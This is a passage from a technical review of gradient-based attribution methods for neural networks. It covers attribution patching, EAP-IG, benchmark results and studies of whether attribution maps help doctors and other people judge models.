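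Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier. For each of 100 photographs, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded the fall in the logit. This fall had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the filter's gradient times its activation. Switching off an average of 3.7 of these filters together was enough to change the predicted class. Classifiers trained on only five filters were 69% accurate when the filters were chosen by conductance and 57% accurate when they were chosen by gradient times activation.

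They warn that the first test favours gradient times activation because switching off one filter is much like taking a derivative. More fundamentally, conductance can disagree with such a test because its scores must sum to the total change in output, while the effects of switching off each part separately need not. In F = x₁h, setting either factor to zero lowers the output from 18 to 0, so the two effects total 36, but the scores must sum to 18.

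### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023 as a first-order estimate of activation patching. If a component has the value a on the original prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect on the output measure M is

(a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

with the derivative taken on the original prompt. For a component whose value is a list of numbers, the estimate multiplies entry by entry and adds. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component, and the final step takes a single line of code, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Hanna and colleagues observe that the formula is essentially gradient times input with a baseline.

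It therefore fails under saturation. Suppose a logit difference M depends on two heads, a and b, as M = 3·min(a, 1) + b. On the original prompt, a = 3 and b = 1, so M = 4. On the corrupted prompt, a and b are both 0.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −3 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | −1 |
| IG, 5 steps | −1.8 | −1 |
| IG, 30 steps | −2.7 | −1 |

At a = 3 the output is flat, so attribution patching ranks head A last, although head A matters three times as much as head B. IG with five steps samples a at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first point lies on the slope, so the average derivative is 0.6 and the score is −1.8. Its magnitude is 40% too small but still large enough to rank head A first.

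The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and exact effects for many connections and reports a weak fit (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the true size. In one of the worst cases, the researchers gradually moved the connection's value towards its corrupted value. The output rose more and more slowly, so the initial slope exaggerated the total effect.

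How closely attribution patching matches exact patching depends on the model and the component. On 100 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found a correlation of only 0.006 between the two for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Their own method, which replaces the derivative with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, raised the correlation to 0.956. In transformers, this means treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. If a component matters only because it changes where a later head attends, the method therefore attributes no effect to it through that head, so a high correlation on one task may not carry over to others.

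### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error in attribution patching to the rest of the network rather than the patched component. The largest term the estimate omits is half the curvature of M in the direction δ = a′ − a. This curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature made it less accurate.

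Zhang and Wang instead add the network's curvature term, either once or in five smaller steps. They compared the results with IG applied to one head at a time. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
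| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |

In GPT-2, one attention head that ranked 7th by exact patching ranked 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Correcting the estimate moved the head to 12th. On the Pythia model, a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

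When only one head changes and the rest of the input stays fixed, completeness implies that IG must approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. But IG's error on Pythia-410M was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.8% with about 40. Too few steps can't explain this, so IG and patching probably measured slightly different things.

Zhang and Wang call IG infeasible on models of 8 billion parameters or more because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. By their own count, though, the five-step correction also needs ten backward passes per head, and they ran it on Llama. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per head and prompt, so an analyst who doubts a particular head's estimate can patch that head directly and get the exact value with less computation. Gradients save computation when one backward pass scores all components together.

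### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues designed their method, EAP-IG, to keep that saving. It scores edges, the connections from one component u to a later component v. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in u's output by the derivative of the loss with respect to v's input, taken on the original prompt. EAP-IG averages this derivative over m blended prompts:

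score of edge (u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂zᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and L is the output measure with its sign reversed. The k-th blend mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts, with a share k/m from the original. The model then runs on the blend as usual. Because every edge uses the same blends, the cost is m times that of EAP, whatever the number of edges.

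In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, five steps were enough, far fewer than IG usually needs, and results were similar for any number from 3 to 50. They suggest that few steps suffice because two similar prompts lie closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because finding the right edges may not require an accurate integral. Averaging the derivatives on the original and corrupted prompts did as well on five of six tasks.

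EAP-IG is not a path method, because it averages the derivative first and then multiplies by the whole change in u. Its scores need not sum to the change in output. For F = x₁h, the methods give the following amounts, written as the output lost when a component goes to its baseline value:

| Method | x₁ | h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one at a time | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Attribution patching | 18 | 18 | 36 |
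| Conductance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| IG on a straight line between hidden values | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| EAP-IG rule, many steps | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Attribution patching is exact here because F is linear in each factor separately. IG-based scores are closer to exact patching than attribution patching is when saturation is the problem, but they can be further from it when components interact.

Hanna and colleagues use the scores to build a circuit, a small set of edges that carries out the task. They start from the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. After reaching a chosen number of edges, they remove components that receive no input. They then run the model with every edge outside the circuit carrying its corrupted value and measure faithfulness, the share of the original behaviour that remains. For IOI, a circuit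 with a logit difference of 3.2 would score (3.2 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03) = 0.84.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were generally at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The largest gap was in subject–verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges because it missed a crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. On IOI, however, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8. EAP-IG also did better than EAP in two larger models, with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters.

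EAP-IG scores had correlations above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, but their errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. EAP's ranking of all edges agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG's did. EAP-IG's ranking agreed better only among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

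Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of them. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The CPR scores below come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition that used the same benchmark.

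| Model and task | CMD, exact patching | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Gemma, IOI | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Llama, IOI | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Llama, arithmetic | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
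| Gemma, multiple choice | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| Llama, multiple choice | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Gemma, ARC easy | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Llama, ARC easy | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Llama, ARC challenge | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average. It beats EAP on CPR in all eleven rows, but a CPR well above 1 means that many circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that work against it. CMD better measures whether a circuit behaves like the model, and EAP-IG's lead on CMD depends on one row. Over all eleven rows, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP 0.075 (lower is better), but without Qwen on IOI, EAP-IG averages 0.073 and EAP 0.068.

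The CMD score also gives little information about small circuits. It is an area over all circuit sizes up to 100% of the edges, so circuits with fewer than a tenth of the edges, which are the easiest for people to study, determine only about a tenth of it. A random ranking scores about 0.75, as it would if it recovered nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them.

The weak results for exact patching on Qwen are more surprising. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They add that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. On a small model built to contain a known IOI circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 at distinguishing circuit edges from other edges, compared with 0.73 for EAP, 0.71 for EAP-IG and 0.44 for a random ranking. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a score so far below random,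 and there may be a problem with the signs of the effects. Whatever the cause, a method can closely reproduce single-edge patching and still not find the most faithful circuit.

Marks and colleagues' variant of EAP-IG blends the components' values, one layer at a time, instead of the embeddings. It scored 0.81 on the known circuit, but it multiplies the computation by the number of layers. On ARC with Llama, its CMD was 0.30 on the easy questions and 0.37 on the challenging ones, worse than both methods in the table.

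Scores also vary with the sample of prompts. One team in the competition described by Arad and colleagues found edges whose EAP-IG scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. Removing these edges and changing how edges were selected lowered the CMD for Qwen on IOI from 0.02 to 0.01, but raised it for Llama on multiple choice from 0.14 to 0.45.

### Attribution over sparse-autoencoder features

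A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a component's values as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They hope each feature has one meaning. Attribution can then rank these features instead of attention heads.

Marks and colleagues used IG to estimate the effects of sparse autoencoder features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that their relevance method produced circuits about as faithful as IG's, with less computation, when both were applied to features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The model has only 70 million parameters, so this is limited evidence about current systems. Zhang and Wang warn that the autoencoder's nonlinear step adds further error to gradient estimates.

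Accurate scores do not guarantee that the features are useful. In a separate part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested whether features isolate a specific concept, such as the answer to a question, by changing them and checking the output. On easy ARC questions with Gemma, changing ordinary dimensions produced the expected output in 82% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for autoencoder features.

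### Attribution to input tokens

People who use a language model more often ask which words in the prompt led to an answer. IG can score tokens through their embeddings, but the scores depend heavily on the baseline.

If the corrupted prompt is the baseline in the IOI example, only the second "John" differs between the two prompts. By completeness, that token receives the entire change of about 3.77, and "Mary" receives zero even though it is the answer. This correctly explains why the model prefers Mary to John in the original prompt but not in the corrupted one. With zero embeddings as the baseline, every token can receive credit, but the comparison is with an input that contains no words. A contrasting prompt must also match the original token by token, which is easy for templates but hard for a long document.

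Long outputs require more computation. IG needs about 500 steps on some language models, so explaining each token of a 200-token answer separately takes about 100,000 gradients. An analyst can instead explain the log-probability of the whole answer, which takes only about 500. This log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and IG is linear, so each prompt word's score is the sum of its scores for the separate tokens. A word that made one part of the answer more likely and another part less likely may therefore score near zero.

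The analyst must also decide how to treat the part of the answer that the model has already written. If it counts as input, "San" may get nearly all the credit for "Francisco", and the prompt little. If it stays fixed, the scores miss the prompt's influence on each token through earlier tokens in the answer.

The benchmark results for EAP-IG concern edges between components, tested on paired prompts with short answers, so they do not establish how faithful token scores are. An analyst can test a token score by replacing the token with a plausible alternative and measuring the change in the answer's probability, which requires one extra run per token.

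### What agreement with patching establishes

When a gradient method agrees with activation patching, its scores predict how the tested model's output on the tested prompts would change if one component's activation were replaced with a specific value. This agreement is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because the prediction could have failed, but it does not show that the component normally does what the patch suggests.

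Suppose a head always outputs a value near 50, and the logit difference is a tenth of that value. The head outputs 50 on the original prompt and 49 on the corrupted one. Replacing its output with 49 lowers the logit difference by only 0.1, because the output barely depends on which prompt the model receives. Replacing it with zero lowers the difference by 5, and IG with a zero baseline gives exactly the same value. Both results mostly measure the effect of removing a constant that the rest of the network relies on, which puts the network in a state it never otherwise reaches.

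Using values from a second prompt avoids this problem for each individual component, because the component does produce those values on that prompt. But the combination of values across components may still be unnatural. When Hanna and colleagues test a small circuit, about 98% of the edges carry values from the corrupted prompt and the rest respond to the original, a mixture that no single prompt would produce.

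The choice of second prompt also affects what the test measures. If the corrupted IOI prompt replaced "Mary" with a random name, the test would measure how the model recalls the right name instead of how it tells the two people apart. Components that behave the same on both prompts, such as a head that detects that a name should come next, get a score of zero from every method here because patching them changes nothing.

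Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components without corrupted prompts by looking for directions shared by the gradients of many paraphrases, taken with respect to the model's weights. They report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in two small models. However, the test that scores the ranking still replaces components with their values on corrupted prompts.

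## Studies with people and reports from scientific use

An attribution can describe a network correctly without helping the person who reads it. To test whether attribution maps help, researchers give people a task, show the maps to only some of them, and compare the two groups' decisions.

### Doctors grading eye disease

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, on a five-level scale from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 diabetic patients. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow. They graded either unaided, with a chart of a model's predicted grades, or with both the chart and an integrated gradients (IG)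 heatmap.

The table shows how well the readers detected moderate or worse disease, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Sensitivity is the share of patients with moderate or worse disease whom the readers identified, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom they correctly judged not to have it.

| | Unaided | Grades only | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
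| Specificity | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Most of the gain came from the grades. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have moderate or worse disease. At these rates, adding the heatmap to the grades would find about one more case and raise about five more false alarms. The intervals for the two conditions overlap, so these small differences are uncertain.

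Readers given both grades and heatmaps were more accurate at exact grading for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (P = 0.006). The way software displays heatmaps may be one reason. If it scales each map to its own highest score, even a healthy eye will have bright spots, however small the scores are, and readers may mistake them for lesions.

Both kinds of help made readers more confident but slower. Nale (2018) reports that the help added 10 to 30 seconds per image in a conference version of the study with nine readers. Readers graded faster as the experiment went on, most of all with heatmaps, so part of the delay was probably time spent learning to read them.

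The benefit also depended on the reader. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, general ophthalmologists working alone gave the correct grade 46.3% of the time, retina specialists 62.3% and the model 57.9%. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists matched the model, and the specialists did better than both the model and their own unassisted grading.

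Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, use two photographs to illustrate the benefit of showing doctors the model's grades. In the first, two of three unaided doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three who saw the grades caught it. In the second, the model assigned the highest probability to "no disease" but some to "moderate", the correct grade. Two of three unaided doctors saw no disease, while all three who saw the grades answered correctly. Both examples come from the grades-only condition, so they show the value of predicted probabilities, not heatmaps.

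A later review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, states that the heatmaps made grading more accurate than the model's predictions alone did. But the study concludes that, for most cases, showing grades with a heatmap was only as effective as showing grades alone. The study is therefore good evidence for showing doctors the predicted grades, but weak evidence for adding IG heatmaps.

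### Maps from the wrong model

The retinopathy study had no condition in which doctors saw a misleading heatmap, so we can't tell how much the content of the maps mattered. Chu, Roy and Andreas included such conditions in a randomised trial (*Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, 2020) in which 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces.

Some participants saw only the photograph, and others also saw a model's prediction. Three further groups saw the same prediction with a map. The first group saw the model's own IG map, the second saw an IG map from another model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, and the third saw a map of random blobs near the edge of the picture.

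| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and its own IG map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the other model's IG map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random blobs | 8.7 |
| Prediction from a model with a name and a face | 8.0 |

The prediction improved accuracy, but adding any of the maps did not change it significantly. Introducing the model as a teammate called Pat did as well as explaining its predictions. The maps also had no significant effect on how closely people followed the model. Participants rated the correct maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, compared with 5.05 for maps from the other model and 4.71 for random maps.

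The trial could reliably detect a difference of one year between groups, so it does not rule out a benefit of a few months. The maps showed the sum of the absolute IG scores of each pixel's colour channels, so a participant could see that the model had used the area around the eyes but not whether that area had raised or lowered the predicted age. Knowing the direction might have helped. Participants also had only a short guide to the maps, although Chu and colleagues note that in earlier work on another task, training people to read saliency maps did not help when they could also see the model's predictions.

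### Learning to predict a model

People who understand a model should be able to predict its answers on new inputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to test attribution maps with 1,150 participants recruited online. Participants first studied images with the model's answers and, in most groups, an attribution map. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a map can reveal the model's answer.

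The score is the participants' accuracy divided by that of a group that trained without maps, combined over three sessions. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The control map marks visually striking parts of the image and does not depend on the model. Grad-CAM is a coarser gradient method that marks regions by combining the outputs of a late layer.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
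|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Absolute derivative | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. In the last session, people who had trained with IG maps correctly predicted its answers 73.2% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without maps. The maps also helped with a model that classified leaves, which is hard for non-botanists. They did not help with a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified.

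Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested. However, Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average over the three tasks, and each condition had only 30 participants per task, so the methods' ranking is uncertain. They also found that no measure of faithfulness predicted when a method would help people, which is a further reason not to choose a method by its deletion score alone.

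Results were less favourable for text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used models that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People manage this only about 60% of the time, while the language model BERT reached 89.8%, so participants had few useful preconceptions about which words mattered. They guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. During training, they saw highlighted words and could watch the prediction change as they typed.

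More than 40% of edits were to highlighted words, so participants did pay attention to the highlights. But once the highlights were removed, people who had trained with IG or LIME on BERT were no better at lowering its confidence than those who had trained without explanations. Participants did improve significantly after seeing the word weights of a simple linear model that imitated BERT. A likely reason is that a word's weight in a linear model is the same in every review, while its IG score in BERT depends on the surrounding words. A participant who learns from one review that "family" pointed to a fake may find that the word has little effect in the next.

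### Looking for a fault that nobody has mentioned

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that IG is not guaranteed to detect a spurious feature, but an engineer might still notice one in practice. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one kind of attribution map. They rated each model from 1 (definitely do not sell it) to 5 (definitely sell it).

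One model had learned to recognise the background instead of the animal. Testers with gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. Testers with IG maps gave both models a median of 3. Most testers noticed that the maps for the faulty model did not mark the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended selling it. Testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

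Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished faults that people suspect from those they do not. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of prepubescent children, so a model learned to infer the age group from the tag. They compared maps using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

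When an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's IG maps had a similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. An engineer who already suspects the tag can use these maps to confirm it. But a sound model's IG maps had a similarity of 0.46 to the same ideal map. Because the baseline was black, IG gives a bright tag a score wherever the derivatives are not exactly zero, even if the tag hardly ever changes the predicted class. When the fault was a blurred background instead of a tag, the faulty model's maps had a similarity of only 0.19 to the ideal map.

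An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On these, IG maps from the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35, so the maps did differ. This difference helps little in practice, because the engineer has only one model and nothing to compare it with. Even two sound models can produce different maps, as the retrained electrocardiogram classifiers did.

The 2022 paper also includes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. They saw SmoothGrad maps, not IG maps, or one of two other kinds of explanation, or only predictions. These are their median ratings, where 5 means that they would definitely recommend the model:

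| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Similar training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. The table supports a slightly milder conclusion, since SmoothGrad did make people less favourable to the faulty model. But it only moved them to the middle of the scale, where a company might well still use the model. The only group that rejected the model had received a warning and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a model responds to something the user names in advance, such as a tag.

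These results are compatible with the success of maps in the husky and wolf task, where every picture showed a background, so participants had many chances to see which part the maps marked. A hospital tag that appears in only one class is easier to miss.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation reveal them. Such a score measures how much information the explanations contain, not whether a person would notice it, and the ratings above suggest that people often would not act on it.

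### Recent studies of heatmaps

Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide more evidence about how people respond to heatmaps in general than about any one gradient method. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw saliency maps alongside other explanations were 81.7% accurate, compared with 75% for those who saw only the other explanations. The paper presents this as a sign that the maps help, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (one-sided P = 0.09).

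Radiologists were less positive in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which concerns a muscle disease. Seven judged five saliency maps, and most said the maps had limited diagnostic value. They complained of misplaced highlights and unsuitable colour scales.

An implausible map may also lead doctors to reject a correct prediction. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that the model identified correctly. Seven of eight readers thought the heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven of eight kept their original benign diagnosis. The researchers picked out this single case as controversial, and it doesn't show what the readers would have done without the heatmap.

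Explanations can also change confidence without changing accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, then saw an AI system's answer and, after that, an explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. Logic puzzles are very different from medical imaging, but the result is a reason to interpret the doctors' higher confidence in the retinopathy study cautiously.

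### Comparison with experts' markings

Studies with readers are expensive, so researchers often compare heatmaps with regions that doctors have marked. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) summarises a benchmark of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM located disease best, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts.

Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative map would score. If a tumour covers 2% of a mammogram, a uniform map places 2% of its total inside the tumour. A map that places 10% there does five times better than chance, but the same score would only match chance for a tumour that covers 10% of the image. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), which tests Grad-CAM and IG, therefore measures maps against chance. It also cites work in which a map of where lesions usually occur, made without using the image, outscored maps from trained classifiers.

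As with objects marked in ordinary photographs, a good score doesn't show that the classifier relies on the marked region, and a faithful map can score badly.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether the maps could warn doctors of wrong predictions. It used data from three sites, two network architectures and three explanation methods, and concluded that overlap between a map and a box drawn by an expert should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. It also cites a study by Mamun and colleagues of models moved to a new hospital. The maps stayed largely within the lungs while the models' stated probabilities became less reliable, so a doctor who checked only that the map marked the lungs would have missed the decline.

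### Cases from the 2017 paper

Case reports describe what an analyst found by applying a method to a particular model. They have no comparison group, so the strength of their evidence depends on how the analyst checked the finding. Sundararajan and colleagues describe several case reports in the paper that introduced IG.

In one case, researchers applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. They used the zero embedding as the baseline and attributed each prediction to the words of the question. Most of the results matched rules that people already use, such as "how many" indicating a number. The scores also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates a number too. In a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer.

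This looks like an accident of the training data, where questions about people called Charles may often have been yes/no questions. The paper reports no further test. One could replace "charles" with another first name to see whether the yes/no score falls, and add "charles" to questions that ask for a number. Both tests take a few runs of the network.

The chemistry case has a stronger check. The network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, such as a protein. Its inputs are features of the molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms, and the baseline sets them all to zero. In one version of the network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical attribution scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious because an atom's neighbours affect its chemical behaviour.

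Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond had to contribute equally. The attributions led them to this fault, but anyone can confirm it from the network's design without trusting IG. The finding is about how the network computes its output and adds nothing new about molecules.

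The paper also applied IG to a retinopathy network, with a black baseline. The scores concentrated on lesions visible in the photograph. They were negative inside the lesions and positive around the edges, which the paper interprets to mean that the network focuses on the boundary.

For a dark lesion, there is another possible reading. Suppose the network simply measures how much darker the centre is than its surroundings:

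F = x_surround − x_centre

If the brightness is 0.6 around the lesion and 0.2 inside it, IG with a black baseline attributes 0.6 to the surroundings and −0.2 to the centre. The network is detecting a dark spot, so a brighter centre would lower the output more, but the centre still gets a negative score because it is brighter than the baseline. With a white baseline, the scores would be −0.4 for the surroundings and 0.8 for the centre, and the centre would appear to be the main evidence. Agreement with visible lesions is therefore better evidence of which regions the network uses than of how it uses them.

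### Cases with a test attached

Mudrakarta and colleagues (2018) used IG to find words that question-answering models ignored, and then built test questions from what they found. Used this way, attributions provide hypotheses to test. For example, if a model answers "How many red chairs are in the room?" and IG assigns nearly all the score to "how many", an analyst can ask about blue chairs or tables and see whether the answer stays the same. An unchanged answer shows a fault in the model, whether or not IG is reliable. If the answer changes, the attribution was misleading, but finding that out took only a few model runs.

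McCloskey and colleagues (2019) tested whether attribution can be used to discover chemical rules. They labelled molecules according to binding rules they chose, so they knew which atoms should matter, and trained networks to predict the labels. Some networks predicted accurately, but their attributions highlighted the wrong atoms. The experiment resembles a real scientific use, unlike an image benchmark with a planted feature, because a chemist would read the highlighted atoms as a theory of how a molecule binds.

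Such a result could arise because the network learned a different rule. If two fragments always occur together in the data, a network can predict perfectly from either, and the attribution would then describe the network correctly but not the chemistry. IG could also have misdescribed a network that had learned the intended rule. Running the network on molecules that contain only one of the fragments can help distinguish these explanations. In either case, accuracy on held-out data from the same source is not enough to justify reading the highlighted atoms as a mechanism. A chemist needs to make new molecules for which the proposed rule and its rivals give different predictions, and measure whether they bind.

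### Why published cases are a biased sample

Researchers have more reason to publish an IG map when it reveals something, so we don't know how many analysts used IG maps and missed a real fault, or wasted time on one that did not exist. Even careful analysts will sometimes find striking patterns by chance. If each of 20 models independently had a 5% chance of producing a striking but meaningless map, the chance of at least one such map would be 64%.

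Readers also tend to accept plausible maps, and in the age-guessing trial they gave even random blobs fairly good ratings. Trust ratings cannot correct for this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision looked at plain gradient maps from three kinds of network and rated how far they agreed that each map gave them enough information and made them trust the model's classification. These ratings measure how convincing people find the maps, but a convincing map of a faulty model does harm. To test whether a map deserves trust, a study has to include untrustworthy models and record whether people reject them.
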